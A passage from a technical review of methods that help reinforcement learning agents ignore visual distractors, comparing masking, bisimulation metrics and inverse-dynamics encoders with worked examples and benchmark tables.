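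The SGQN scores in the first and last columns are identical for every task, so Wang, Lin and colleagues probably copied them. Grooten and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, repeating each action for four steps in every task, whereas T2RD repeats actions twice in the spinning task and eight times in the pole task. The number of repeats can affect how well an agent learns even the unaltered task. SGQN scored 985 on the unaltered spinning task in its original paper but 597 in the rerun, and SODA scored only 147 on unaltered standing in the rerun. The lower scores in the middle column are therefore partly due to poor learning rather than poor transfer.

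The difference between MaDi and SGQN is too small to rank them. MaDi scored higher on three of the five tasks, while SGQN was far ahead on walking (718 to 504) and spinning (554 to 358). When the camera and colors also changed, SGQN averaged 473 over six tasks and MaDi 459. Both beat SVEA's 363, although hiding the background does not correct a tilted view of the body.

### World models that redraw the image

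Moving backgrounds are a particular problem for agents that plan with a world model trained to reconstruct each image, because the usual reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally. In an image of 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, suppose the agent's body covers 5%, or 353 pixels, and a video fills the other 6,703. Reducing the squared error by 0.01 per background pixel lowers the total loss by 67. Eliminating an error of 0.1 per body pixel lowers it by 35, and doing the same for a ball of 10 pixels lowers it by 1. A network with limited capacity can therefore reduce its loss more by learning the video than by learning where the ball is.

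*Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) uses a separate model for the background. Bertoin and colleagues describe it as a world model that separates features correlated with reward from the background, and Wang, Ze and colleagues describe it as reconstructing the two separately. The part used for control no longer has to store the background video, although the whole system still uses capacity to model it. A timer that correlates with reward would be wrongly included in the part used for control.

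In *Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim et al., 2024), the model receives the full image but reconstructs only the pixels inside a segmentation mask. In the example, this removes the possible gain of 67 from learning the video and keeps the gain of 35 from learning the body. The method also omits the loss where the mask seems unreliable. *Policy-Shaped Prediction* (2024) gives more weight to the segments that most influence the policy. This can help the model keep information about a small ball, but, like SGQN, it depends on the policy already attending to the right things.

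T2RD, which doesn't plan with a world model, provides a more recent comparison of reconstruction targets. When it reconstructed the image's pixels instead of the encoder's output, its score on the hard videos fell from 833 to 486 in the spinning task and from 725 to 653 in the pole task.

### How masks fail, and how to notice

**The mask keeps a spurious feature.** If the television clip restarts with every episode, hiding it would increase the value error, so the Masker may learn to leave it visible. Blending in a photograph at half strength may not help, because the clip can remain readable underneath. When this failure occurs, the mask stays bright over the television and the return drops if the clip starts at a random point.

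**The segmenter loses an object.** SAM-G looks only for objects that someone marked, so it can remove an unmarked obstacle from every image. The agent then keeps hitting the obstacle even in the training scene, where an agent with unmasked images learns to avoid it. A small object is more likely to disappear in some frames and return in others, which causes flicker in the masked video and sudden wrong actions. Average mask accuracy can hide the loss, since a mask that keeps all 600 pixels of an arm but loses all 10 pixels of a ball still keeps 98% of the relevant pixels. In a simulator, the tester can count how often each object is missing from the mask.

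**Masks can remove shadows and contacts that an agent could use.** In a view from above, the distance between a gripper and its shadow can show how high the gripper is. If the mask removes the shadow, the arm may move to the right place but close its fingers too early or stop above the object. An agent trained with the shadow left in should make fewer of these errors. Masking the floor under a walker causes a similar problem, because the floor shows how fast the walker is moving. An agent that never sees the floor in training loses information that could have helped in the ordinary scene, but it also can't come to depend on the floor. This may be one reason SAM-G performs so well when the hard videos remove it.

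Grooten and colleagues occasionally saw completely black masks, which hide the whole image, with an augmentation that uses color thresholds to separate the body from the background. The augmentation otherwise worked well, averaging 751 with the hard videos. Signs of this failure are an average mask value near zero and actions that hardly change from one image to another.

**The distractor lies on the object.** Glare, a sticker or a projected pattern occupies the same pixels as the object's shape, so a mask has to keep both or remove both. A tester can recognize this problem when the mask follows the object's outline correctly but the return still falls when the object's surface changes. As a control, the tester can make the same change in the background, which should have little effect. Varying the object's surface in training, or splitting the encoding as T2RD does, can help if the surface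 is irrelevant to the task. But Wang, Lin and colleagues point out that a robot may need the texture of the terrain to find its way, and their method could discard that texture as style.

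## Grouping observations by reward and consequences: bisimulation methods

A mask needs a rule for deciding which pixels matter, whereas bisimulation compares whole images. It treats two images as equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to equivalent images afterwards. For example, two images of the robot arm are equivalent if they differ only in the television picture behind it.

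### The bisimulation metric

Exact equivalence is fragile, because the smallest difference in reward breaks it. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replaced it with a distance in 2004, the bisimulation metric, and extended it to continuous states in 2011. For two images x and y,

d(x, y) = max over a of [ |R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + γ · W( P(x, a), P(y, a) ) ].

R is the reward, and P(x, a) is the distribution of next images after action a. W is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance d over all pairings of the possible next images of x with those of y. Since d appears on both sides, the usual solution is to start with every distance at 0 and apply the formula until the values settle.

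Suppose the arm has two positions, "near" and "target", and two actions, "reach" and "wait". Reaching moves the arm from near to target, and waiting leaves it where it is. Once at the target, the arm stays there whichever action it takes. The reward is 1 per step at the target and 0 near it. The television switches at random between the news and a film, and γ is 0.9.

The two images of the arm in the near position, one with the news and one with the film, earn the same reward for each action. Each action also moves the arm to the same position in both, so we can pair every next image with one that shows the arm in the same place. Those pairs had distance 0 in the previous round, so the distance between the two original images stays at 0 in every round.

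The rewards at the near position and the target differ by 1. If the arm reaches, both cases end at the target and the distance is 1. If it waits, the two cases remain in different positions, and the distance grows from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71 and approaches 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The formula takes the larger result, so the distance is 10.

Luo and colleagues prove the first result in general, showing that in any exogenous block MDP, all images of the same task state are at distance 0 from each other. An encoder that reproduced these distances exactly would map those images to the same vector, whatever their background.

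### From every action to the agent's own actions

The maximum over actions is impractical for continuous actions such as joint torques. It is also pessimistic, since the distance of 10 comes from waiting forever, which no sensible agent would do. Castro (2020) therefore considered only the actions of the current policy π:

d^π(x, y) = |R^π(x) − R^π(y)| + γ · W( P^π(x), P^π(y) ),

where R^π and P^π are averages over the policy's actions. If the arm always reaches, the distance between near and target is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. This equals the difference between the values of the two positions, which are 9 and 10.

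Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which Amy Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains an encoder φ to reproduce this policy-dependent metric. The version that Luo and colleagues tested trains the encoder with four losses.

1. SAC's value loss, as in an ordinary agent.

2. A reward-prediction loss, ( R̂(φ(x), a) − r )², in which a small network predicts the reward from the encoding and the action.

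3. A self-prediction loss, −log P̂( φ̄(x′) | φ(x), a ), in which another network predicts the encoding of the next image. It outputs a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The bar means that this loss doesn't adjust the encoder through its target.

4. The metric loss, for which the algorithm draws two experiences from memory and compares them:

( ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ W₂ )², with W₂ = √( ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖σ₁ − σ₂‖² ).

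W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance with a simple formula for normal distributions. If the predicted means are 0.3 apart and the standard deviations are 0.4 apart, W₂ is 0.5. With rewards of 1 and 0 and γ = 0.99, the two encodings should then be 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 1.495 apart. If they are only 0.8 apart, the loss is 0.695² ≈ 0.48, and training pushes them farther apart.

The first three losses alone make up DeepMDP, an earlier method by Gelada and colleagues (2019). These losses train the encoder to keep what it needs to predict rewards and its own future outputs, but they don't explicitly require it to discard anything. As with T2RD, the encoder could keep a predictable television clip and still have a low self-prediction loss. Only the metric loss directly trains the encoder to represent two images of the same state on different backgrounds similarly. Comparing DBC with DeepMDP therefore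 shows what the metric loss adds.

### Other ways to measure the distance

Finding the best pairing of next images is expensive in general. MICo, by Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), avoids it by drawing the next images x′ and y′ independently:

u(x, y) = |R^π(x) − R^π(y)| + γ E[ u(x′, y′) ].

The algorithm can take both next images from memory, so it needs no model to predict them. But a state can have a nonzero distance to itself. Suppose the policy's action leads with equal probability to one of two final states, which are 2 apart and each 0 from itself. Two independent draws differ half the time, so with γ = 0.9 the original state's distance to itself is 0.9 × ½ × 2 = 0.9. The best pairing would match each final state with itself and give 0. Two images of the same arm against different backgrounds can therefore have a nonzero distance under MICo, unless both the policy and the task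 are deterministic.

SimSR (Zang, Li and Wang, 2022) measures the distance between encodings as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for identical vectors. It scales every encoding to length 1, samples the next encodings from a learned model, and also trains on self-prediction. Its distances can't exceed 2, so it couldn't represent the distance of 10 in the arm example.

RAP, by Chen and Pan (2022), corrects the reward term. Suppose the policy acts partly at random and earns either 0 or 1 with equal probability in a given state. Two images of that state have the same average reward, but a reward sampled from one will differ from a reward sampled from the other half the time. RAP recovers the difference between the averages from

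(E r₁ − E r₂)² = E(r₁ − r₂)² − Var r₁ − Var r₂,

which is 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 here. It trains a network to estimate the variances.

Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021) replaced the reward term with the difference between the optimal policy's actions in x and y. Their policy similarity metric adds this difference to the discounted distance between the situations that follow. A reward-based metric can separate situations that require the same behavior, such as the openings of the short and long Ninja levels. The policy similarity metric treats these openings as similar for as long as the same moves work in both. The researchers then trained policy similarity embeddings with a contrastive loss, which draws encodings together in proportion to this similarity. The method first needs good actions for the training levels.

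### Where theory and practice part

The policy-dependent metric is guaranteed to remove noise only if the policy ignores that noise. Luo and colleagues prove this guarantee and show with a counterexample that an optimal policy isn't enough. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that one action earns 0.9 now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and 1 at the next step. The two actions are equally good, so a policy that takes the first during the news and the second during the film is optimal. But two images of the same arm position, one from each program, are now 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 apart, and the metric loss trains the encoder to preserve the difference between the programs. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover agents that already respond to a distractor, for which it would be most useful.

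The data create further problems. The metric is defined for the current policy, but the rewards in memory come from older versions of it. The loss also pulls two images together only if similar pairs occur in the data. When the television clip restarts with every episode, for example, memory contains almost no images of the arm at the target with an early frame behind it. An encoder could then reproduce nearly every distance in the data from the frame number, even though the true metric doesn't depend on the frame. Training with a bisimulation loss therefore still requires varied data when a spurious feature is correlated with reward.

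Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) described a different failure, which occurs when rewards are sparse. If every reward in memory is 0, an encoder that outputs the same vector for every image has a metric loss of 0. The reward and the next encoding are then perfectly predictable, so the other auxiliary losses in DBC don't prevent this collapse. Their version of DBC limits the length of the encoding vectors, adds an exploration bonus, and trains the encoder to infer which action led from one image to the next.

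### Testing the encoder as well as the agent

Papers on these methods usually reported returns, and a higher return can have many causes. Luo and colleagues also measured how well each encoder ignored noise. For every test image they drew 16 images of the same task state with different noise, and 16 images from other moments of the agent's experience. If the average distance between encodings is Pos for the first group and Neg for the second, the denoising factor is

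DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos).

If a new background moves the arm's encoding by 0.5 on average, and the encoding of a random other image is 2.0 away, the factor is (2.0 − 0.5)/(2.0 + 0.5) = 0.6. The factor is 1 for an encoder that ignores noise completely and about 0 for one that reacts only to the background, because images of the same arm with new backgrounds are then as far away as random other images.

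A high factor doesn't show that the encoder has kept everything the task needs. An encoder that encoded only whether the arm was on the left or right would score 1, since changing the background would never affect its output. The factor also depends on which states the policy visits, so comparing agents that behave differently can be misleading. It is most useful when considered alongside the return. If return falls on a new background while the factor stays near 1, the encoder probably isn't the cause.

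### The 2025 large-scale study

Luo and colleagues compared five metric methods with SAC and DeepMDP in 370 combinations of task and noise. In 230 of these, agents received the simulator's physical measurements, such as joint angles, along with random numbers, and each combination had 12 training runs. The other 140 used images and had five training runs each, with in-distribution tests in 84 and out-of-distribution tests in 56.

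The table shows average returns calculated from their per-task results. In the first column, agents received the measurements plus 32 random numbers with a standard deviation of 8. The other columns are in-distribution tests on images. DBC-normed is Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's version of DBC with only the limit on length, so the study doesn't test their other remedies for collapse.

| Method | Measurements with strong noise (20 tasks) | Clean background (14 tasks) | Color photograph as background (14 tasks) |
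|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 502 | 675 | 597 |
| DeepMDP | 506 | 699 | 623 |
| DBC | 304 | 513 | 444 |
| DBC-normed | 642 | 692 | 543 |
| MICo | 552 | 707 | 675 |
| RAP | 469 | 801 | 706 |
| SimSR | 843 | 675 | 625 |

DBC, the usual baseline for new metric methods, did worst in every column. SAC and DeepMDP, which have no metric loss, did about as well as most of the others on images. The small differences between image scores mean little, because many individual tasks had confidence intervals hundreds of points wide.

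RAP did best on images, but this is weak evidence for its metric. Luo and colleagues used the settings from RAP's published code, which give the angle between encodings a weight of one millionth. They say this weight "almost disables metric learning". RAP also used longer encodings and lower learning rates than most of the other methods. More than half of its lead over DeepMDP on clean images comes from one task, reaching a target with an arm, where RAP scored 930 and DeepMDP 136.

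Self-prediction and normalization could also explain SimSR's large lead on noisy measurements. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed self-prediction. They then added layer normalization to the other methods on six of the tasks. This rescales the numbers in each encoding to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies a learned scale and shift. DeepMDP's average rose from 364 to 790, about the same as SimSR's 776, but DBC's rose only from 226 to 312. DBC has the same reward-prediction and self-prediction losses as DeepMDP, so its metric loss seems to have hurt performance more than it helped.

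The most direct test trained a separate encoder on data collected by a SAC agent, without letting the encoder influence the agent. Any difference in denoising therefore came from the encoder's losses, not the agent's behavior. Metric losses alone removed some noise, but self-prediction alone removed more. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction helped only slightly, and adding a metric loss generally didn't improve the denoising factor. MICo's denoising factor was low, as one would expect from its nonzero self-distances.

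This result may not carry over fully to video backgrounds. The separate-encoder test that Luo and colleagues discuss used six tasks with measurements and independent random noise. Such noise doesn't help predict the future, so self-prediction doesn't train the encoder to keep it. A video that plays in order is predictable, so a metric loss could help more there. MICo did particularly well with color videos, although the researchers don't show that its metric was the reason.

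The image results also cast doubt on earlier evidence. Most papers on metric methods had tested with grayscale videos, which are barely harder than a clean background. Plain SAC also lost little when those videos changed, so a good score in that setting is not evidence that a metric removed the distraction. Color videos caused a larger drop in the out-of-distribution test, and still photographs were hard for every method. In the photograph tests, agents saw only one background during training, so training did little to teach them to ignore it.

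Tomar, Mishra and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021 in *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*. A simple baseline with reward prediction and self-prediction outperformed DBC on six DeepMind Control tasks with distractors and on Atari games. Amy Zhang, who led the work on DBC, was a co-author. The later study extends this finding from one metric method to five and adds the evidence from the encoders.

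These results favor starting with reward prediction, self-prediction and layer normalization, and adding a metric loss only if it improves on that combination enough to justify the extra computation. On images, DeepMDP's updates took 1.44 times as long as SAC's, and DBC's took 2.03 times as long. The study covers only SAC-based agents, mostly in locomotion, and it simplified some of the methods to make them comparable, so a better-tuned metric may still improve on the combination.

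### A revised metric

Two newer papers are relevant to these criticisms, although neither is a direct response to the study. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the policy-dependent metric loses information by averaging rewards before comparing them. In their example, a policy earns a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability in each of two states, but through different actions. The average rewards are equal, and the policy-dependent metric gives a distance of 0 even though the policy acts differently in the two states.

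They first define a distance G between pairs of a state and an action, then average it over the policy's actions to get a distance U between states:

G( (x, a), (y, b) ) = |r(x, a) − r(y, b)| + γ E[ U(x′, y′) ]

U(x, y) = E[ G( (x, a), (y, b) ) ].

Here a and b are drawn independently from the policy in x and y, so the distance keeps the random variation in reward that RAP subtracts. In their example, U assigns a nonzero distance to the two states, but the same formulas give exactly that distance between the first state and itself, so U doesn't distinguish the two states. Like MICo, it can also assign a nonzero distance to two observations of the same arm that differ only in background.

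Measuring distance between state-action pairs helps with old data, because a stored reward remains correct for its state and action even if the current policy would act differently. The training loss compares encodings of these pairs but doesn't enforce the second formula, so the distances between encoded states may not match the average that the theory requires.

The other change replaces the fixed balance between the two terms with a learned weight c. The target becomes (1 − c) times the reward difference plus c times the distance between the next states. Training c on the same squared error as the encoder lets it adapt to the task, but it can also reduce the error by giving less weight to rewards when they are hard to fit. In the version based on MICo, c rose in all nine tasks before it settled.

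Zhang and colleagues added the original and revised MICo and SimSR losses to DrQ-v2 and trained agents for a million steps on nine DeepMind Control tasks. The averages here are calculated from their results. DrQ-v2 alone averaged 401, a figure based on scores from another paper. Adding the original MICo and SimSR losses lowered the average to 298 and 311, respectively, and each did worse than DrQ-v2 alone on seven of the nine tasks. The revised versions averaged 527 and 513, based on three runs per task.

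These agents had no self-prediction loss, so Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that a metric loss can help by itself. They don't test whether it adds anything to self-prediction, which was the main criticism made in 2025. The tasks had no added distractors and they report no denoising factor, so their results are evidence of better learning on clean images, not of robustness to irrelevant features.

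### Bisimulation in a world model

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, avoid distances between pairs of images. Their method, VIBES, changes how Dreamer, an agent that practices inside a learned world model, trains that model. In place of Dreamer's image reconstruction loss, VIBES trains the encoding s to satisfy the two conditions of bisimulation by maximizing the sum over time of

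log [ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / q(sₜ | full history) ] + log p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ).

The last term is high when the encoding predicts the reward. The first term compares two predictions of the next encoding. The world model p receives only the previous encoding and action, while a second network q, the adversary, receives all earlier images, encodings and actions. If p gives the correct next encoding a probability of 0.2 and q gives it 0.8, the term is log 0.25 ≈ −1.39, which suggests that the previous encoding has lost something useful, such as the speed of a ball. Once the encoding keeps that information and p uses it, both predictions are equally good and the term is 0.

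Freed and colleagues prove that if an encoding can meet both conditions exactly, every encoding that maximizes the objective groups histories by a bisimulation relation. They acknowledge that an encoding that keeps every detail also meets both conditions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the encoder discards distractors. VIBES encourages the encoder to discard detail by limiting the encoding's capacity. It does this by scaling each encoding's mean to length 1 and adding a little random noise. This noise also prevents the encoder from meeting the conditions exactly, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

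They tested VIBES on the Distracting Control Suite with backgrounds, colors and cameras all changing, using videos the agents had not seen in training. The table shows average returns after 500,000 steps with 95% confidence intervals. HRSSM is another world model based on bisimulation, and CoRe is a world model that uses a contrastive loss instead of reconstruction. The scores for CoRe and SAC with cropping come from earlier papers.

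| Method | Average over six tasks | Reaching task only |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 ± 29 | 930 ± 12 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 ± 27 | 925 ± 21 |
| HRSSM | 599 ± 58 | 598 ± 63 |
| CoRe | 586 ± 38 | 340 ± 118 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction | 417 ± 49 | 360 ± 280 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 ± 10 | 332 ± 17 |
| SAC with random cropping | 270 ± 55 | 173 ± 22 |
| DBC | 68 ± 12 | 89 ± 21 |

The reaching task accounts for most of VIBES's lead over CoRe. On the other five tasks, VIBES averages 655 and CoRe 635. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods fail to represent the target in the reaching task because the agent's actions don't affect it, whereas VIBES has to represent it to predict the reward.

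The version without the adversary is the most informative for the 2025 debate. It still predicts rewards and its own next encoding, much as DeepMDP does, and it scales its encodings. These parts account for 189 of the 284 points by which the full method beats reconstruction, consistent with Luo and colleagues' findings. But the adversary adds the other 95 points, so here a term derived from bisimulation does improve on self-prediction. The test also addresses a second criticism by using much harder distractors than grayscale video.

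VIBES partly meets a third criterion, because Freed and colleagues examined the encodings as well as the returns. They placed a simulated robot arm in front of 88 scanned indoor scenes and found the five nearest encodings to each image's encoding, excluding images from the same episode. In the cube-lifting task, 8.0% of these neighbors showed the same scene as the original image for VIBES, compared with 40.9% for DreamerV3. An encoder that ignored the background would match scenes about 1.1% of the time. This is good evidence that VIBES filters out backgrounds better than a model trained on reconstruction. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the adversary's effect, because the two agents differ in several other ways.

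Better filtering did not lead to higher returns in those scenes. DreamerV3 averaged 607 on lifting the cube and 851 on turning a faucet, while VIBES averaged 562 and 757. Neither difference was statistically significant, and VIBES used less than a third as many parameters. With enough capacity, a model can apparently store the background and still learn the task, at least when the background stays still within each episode.

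Sparse rewards remain a potential problem. If the agent has never received a reward, an encoder that gives every image the same vector maximizes both terms of the objective, because p and q predict that vector equally well. Still, VIBES averaged 844 on catching a ball in a cup, where reward comes only once the ball is inside. The encodings VIBES learns are also specific to one reward function. If the task changes, the encoder has to learn again, because information it has learned to discard may become essential.

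## Filtering out what the agent cannot control

Bisimulation uses rewards to determine which images are equivalent, so without rewards it can treat all images as the same. The agent's actions provide another signal. A robot arm moves when the agent sends a command, while a television in the background plays regardless, so a record of images and actions can be enough to separate the two.

### Removing the uncontrollable part of the reward

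Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, applied an early form of this idea to short lists of measurements instead of images. They call a part x of the state exogenous if neither the action a nor the rest of the state, e, affects it:

P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a).

Unlike the noise ξ in the exogenous block MDP, x can influence e and the reward. If the reward is a sum, r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a), the value function is also a sum of two parts. The agent can't change the first part, so a policy that is optimal for r_end alone is optimal for the whole task.

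Suppose a driver wants to know which of two routes to work is faster. Traffic delays both routes equally, and the delay varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Each route's own time has a standard deviation of 2 minutes. To estimate the difference between the routes with a standard error of 1 minute, the driver needs 208 trips on each. Subtracting the traffic delay from each trip's time reduces this to 8.

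Their algorithm looks for combinations of measurements whose next value doesn't depend on the action or the rest of the state. It then predicts the reward from these combinations and trains the agent on the remaining reward. In a simulated phone network, where customer demand drives much of the reward, agents trained this way converged in 165 steps. An ordinary agent had made 73% of the same improvement by then and needed another 90 steps for the rest.

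Subtraction can also slow learning if the two parts of the reward tend to cancel out. But it can't hide anything the agent needs, because the agent still receives the entire state.

### What "provable" means for images

*Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the name "block MDP" for problems in which a small number of hidden states produce a possibly infinite number of images, and each image can come from only one state. Its algorithm learns to map images to states by predicting which earlier state and action led to each image. It also finds a policy cover, a set of policies that together reach every state about as reliably as possible.

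"Provable" here means that the amount of experience the algorithm needs has a known upper limit. The limit grows polynomially with the number of hidden states, the length of an episode and the complexity of the family of decoders, but doesn't explicitly depend on the number of possible images. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a good decoder reduces the problem to one with a small table of states.

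In this model, the television frame is part of the hidden state, so the guarantee for the robot arm grows with all 9,000 combinations of position and frame. The exogenous block MDP of Efroni and colleagues allows guarantees that depend only on the nine positions.

Such guarantees assume that the family of decoders or classifiers contains a correct one, and they don't imply that the computation is easy. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) cites proofs that learning in block MDPs is strictly harder than a matching supervised learning problem, unless the learner has access to the hidden states during training, as it might in a simulator.

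### Predicting the action from two images

An inverse model receives two images from the same episode and predicts the action that the agent took after the first. If the images are k steps apart, Bayes' rule gives the best possible prediction:

P(a | x, x′, k) = π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, k) P(ξ′ | ξ, k) / Σ_b π(b | s) P(s′ | s, b, k) P(ξ′ | ξ, k).

The noise term P(ξ′ | ξ, k) is the same for every action, so it cancels, provided that the policy π that collected the data did not respond to the noise. The television frame then adds no information about the action once the arm's position is known, even if the clip restarts with every episode.

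The usual inverse model, which compares consecutive images, can discard information the agent needs. Lamb and colleagues illustrate this with a ring of six positions, where the agent can move left, move right or stay. Suppose an encoder merges opposite positions: 1 and 4 become A, 2 and 5 become B, and 3 and 6 become C. Going from A to B in one step always means "right", from A to C "left", and from A to A "stay". Each transition from B or C also corresponds to only one action. The model therefore predicts every action perfectly, and separating position 1 from position 4 would not reduce its training loss, even if only one of them contains the goal.

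The difference appears when the task is to predict the first action of a two-step trip. From position 1, the agent can reach position 2 by moving right and staying, in either order, so the first action was "right" or "stay" with equal probability. It can reach position 5 only by moving left twice. The merged encoder records both trips as A to B, so it has to give each of the three actions a probability of 1/3. Its average loss on these trips is log 3 ≈ 1.10, compared with ⅔ log 2 ≈ 0.46 for an encoder that separates the positions.

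Predicting the first action from observations several steps apart also helps when the image displays the last action, as a car's brake light does. A one-step model can predict the action from the display alone. Over several steps, this no longer works because the display shows a later action. But if the image displays all recent actions, a multi-step model can rely on the display too.

### PPE: which path led here?

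Efroni and colleagues' algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), predicts a whole sequence of actions, which they call a path. At each time step it does the following:

1. Extend every stored path by each possible action.

2. Run these paths many times in random order and record the final images.

3. Train a classifier to predict from the final image which path the agent took.

4. If the classifier gives two paths nearly the same probability on every image, delete one of them.

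If "forward, left" and "left, forward" take the arm to the same cell, the final image can't show which path the arm took, so PPE keeps only one of the two paths. It ends up with one path for each reachable state.

The number of episodes PPE needs is at most proportional to

S²A²H · ln( |F|SAH / δ ),

where S is the number of task states, A the number of actions, H the episode length, |F| the number of candidate classifiers and δ the allowed probability of failure. With nine positions and four actions, the main factor in the algorithm's sample size is 16 × (9 × 4)² = 20,736 episodes per time step, multiplied by a logarithm. A longer television clip doesn't change the main factor, though a more complicated scene may require a larger family of classifiers.

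PPE's strictest assumption is that the same actions nearly always lead to the same state. The differences between the actual transition probabilities and those of a deterministic model can add up to at most 1/(4SH), and this sum counts each error twice. With nine positions (S) and 20 steps (H), an action can therefore go wrong about once in 1,440 tries, and many real robots would fail more often than that. PPE also needs episodes to start from nearly the same task state.

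Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a "combination lock", where the agent must choose the correct action out of ten at every step to earn the main reward. A random sequence opens a five-step lock about once in 100,000 tries. PPE solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. PPO with an exploration bonus solved only the two shortest, while plain PPO, a bisimulation method, a contrastive method and a one-step inverse model solved none within 500,000 episodes. These results are good evidence that PPE explores well when its assumptions hold, but the lock is deterministic and well suited to the kind of systematic search PPE performs.

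Another test of PPE used a 7 × 7 grid world with moving colored ellipses drawn over the image. After 200,000 episodes per time step, PPE no longer merged any paths that led to different states. Merging such paths is a problem because the agent might never visit one of those states again.

### AC-State: a real arm in front of a television

Lamb and colleagues' method, AC-State, replaces whole paths with the first action. Its loss is

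−log P( aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ), k ),

with k chosen at random between 1 and a maximum K. An encoder that kept the entire image could also minimize this loss, so AC-State adds a bottleneck, which forces the encoder f to output one of a limited number of codes. Among the encoders that predict actions equally well, the theory selects the one that uses the fewest codes.

The proof for AC-State assumes a finite number of states, deterministic movement, a route of at most D steps between any two states, and data from a policy that visits everything and ignores the noise. It shows that the ideal encoder recovers the controllable state but, unlike the proof for PPE, doesn't give the amount of data needed. However, AC-State can learn from one continuous recording without resets.

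In the robot arm experiment, the arm took random actions for six hours, producing 14,000 images. The table shows how often the learned code identified the arm's true position, and the error in predicting how actions change that position.

| Method | Position identified | Error in predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (reconstructs the image) | 20.8% | 82.2% |
| Contrastive method | 33.1% | 66.1% |
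| One-step inverse model | 86.8% | 16.6% |
| AC-State | 99.8% | 0.5% |

The one-step model ignored the television but merged the three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicted. This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers compared the encoder with the true positions instead of inferring its quality from return. They didn't test whether the encoder improves an agent's return on a task with rewards.

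The bottleneck needs somewhat more codes than there are true states. In a maze with 68 true states and eight other agents moving independently, AC-State recovered the movements perfectly with 80 codes, but had a 4.4% error with 70 and a 25.4% error with 50. A designer who doesn't know the number of states should therefore start with more codes than are likely to be needed.

### When several steps are not enough

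*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024), as summarized in *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), identifies cases where AC-State fails even with deterministic movement. To separate two states, AC-State needs a third state from which the agent can reach both in the same number of steps. The smallest such number, called the witness distance, can be larger than D, so setting K to D is not always enough.

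When movement is periodic, there may be no finite K that is enough. If we remove the "stay" action from the ring, as in Lamb and colleagues' original example, every move takes the agent from an odd position to an even one or the reverse. The agent can then never reach positions 2 and 5 from the same place in the same number of steps, so merging them carries no penalty at any k.

The repair is to add a forward model, which predicts the next code from the current code and the action. Suppose an encoder gives two states the same code, but moving right from them leads to states with different codes. The forward model can then do no better than assign each of those codes a probability of 50%, for a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69. The encoder can remove this loss by giving the first two states different codes.

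Without the "stay" action, a forward model doesn't separate opposite positions in the ring, because A still leads to B and B to C whenever the agent moves right. Merging these positions is arguably correct if the aim is to find what the agent controls, since the position alternates between odd and even whatever the agent does. But an agent whose goal is at position 1 and not at position 4 still needs to know whether its position is odd or even.

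Action-bisimulation, from Rudolph and colleagues' *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024), extends a one-step inverse model differently. It compares states by what actions can do in them, now and later, so unlike reward-based bisimulation it needs no reward. It also averages over actions, so it doesn't depend on a particular policy. This should help with an obstacle several moves away, which a one-step model can leave out of its representation until the agent is next to it. But if the one-step model has merged opposite positions in the ring, their futures look the same too, so comparing futures wouldn't separate them.

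Random movement is harder to handle. Du and colleagues allow it if different states have sufficiently different histories, but every television frame is still part of the state in their guarantee. Lamb and colleagues assume deterministic movement in their proof, although their algorithm can run without it. *Sensorimotor World Models* uses a one-step inverse model with continuous states, movement that may be random, and no limit on the number of codes, so the proofs for AC-State don't cover it.

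### ACRO: learning from recordings

*Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information* (Islam, Tomar and colleagues, 2022) adapted AC-State to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. Its method, ACRO, trains an encoder to predict the first action taken between two images up to 15 steps apart, then freezes the encoder and trains a policy and value function on its output. The encoder has no bottleneck and produces continuous vectors, so ACRO can handle tasks like walking.

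They also proved that keeping extra information can harm value learning. Suppose an encoder keeps whether the television picture is bright, but not the frame number that determines whether the next picture will be bright. If an early value estimate depends on brightness, its next training target depends on the frame number, which isn't available to the value function. The ideal encoder avoids this problem because its output contains everything needed to predict its future outputs. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the controllable state, and it doesn't establish how close a trained encoder comes to the ideal.

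ACRO averaged 416 on 12 datasets from three DeepMind Control tasks without distractors, compared with 364 for DrQ-v2 and 288 for a one-step inverse model. Islam and colleagues report that ACRO also did best when the distractors were still images, videos, or a grid of nine agents in which the actions controlled only one. Background videos that changed every episode were among the hardest distractors for every method.

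The comparison with simpler versions is less favorable. The table shows average returns over five runs, grouped by who produced the recordings.

| Encoder training | Random policy | Mixed data from a policy still learning | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRO, up to 15 steps | 83 | 229 | 526 |
| One step | 95 | 241 | 188 |
| Current image only | 1 | 229 | 497 |
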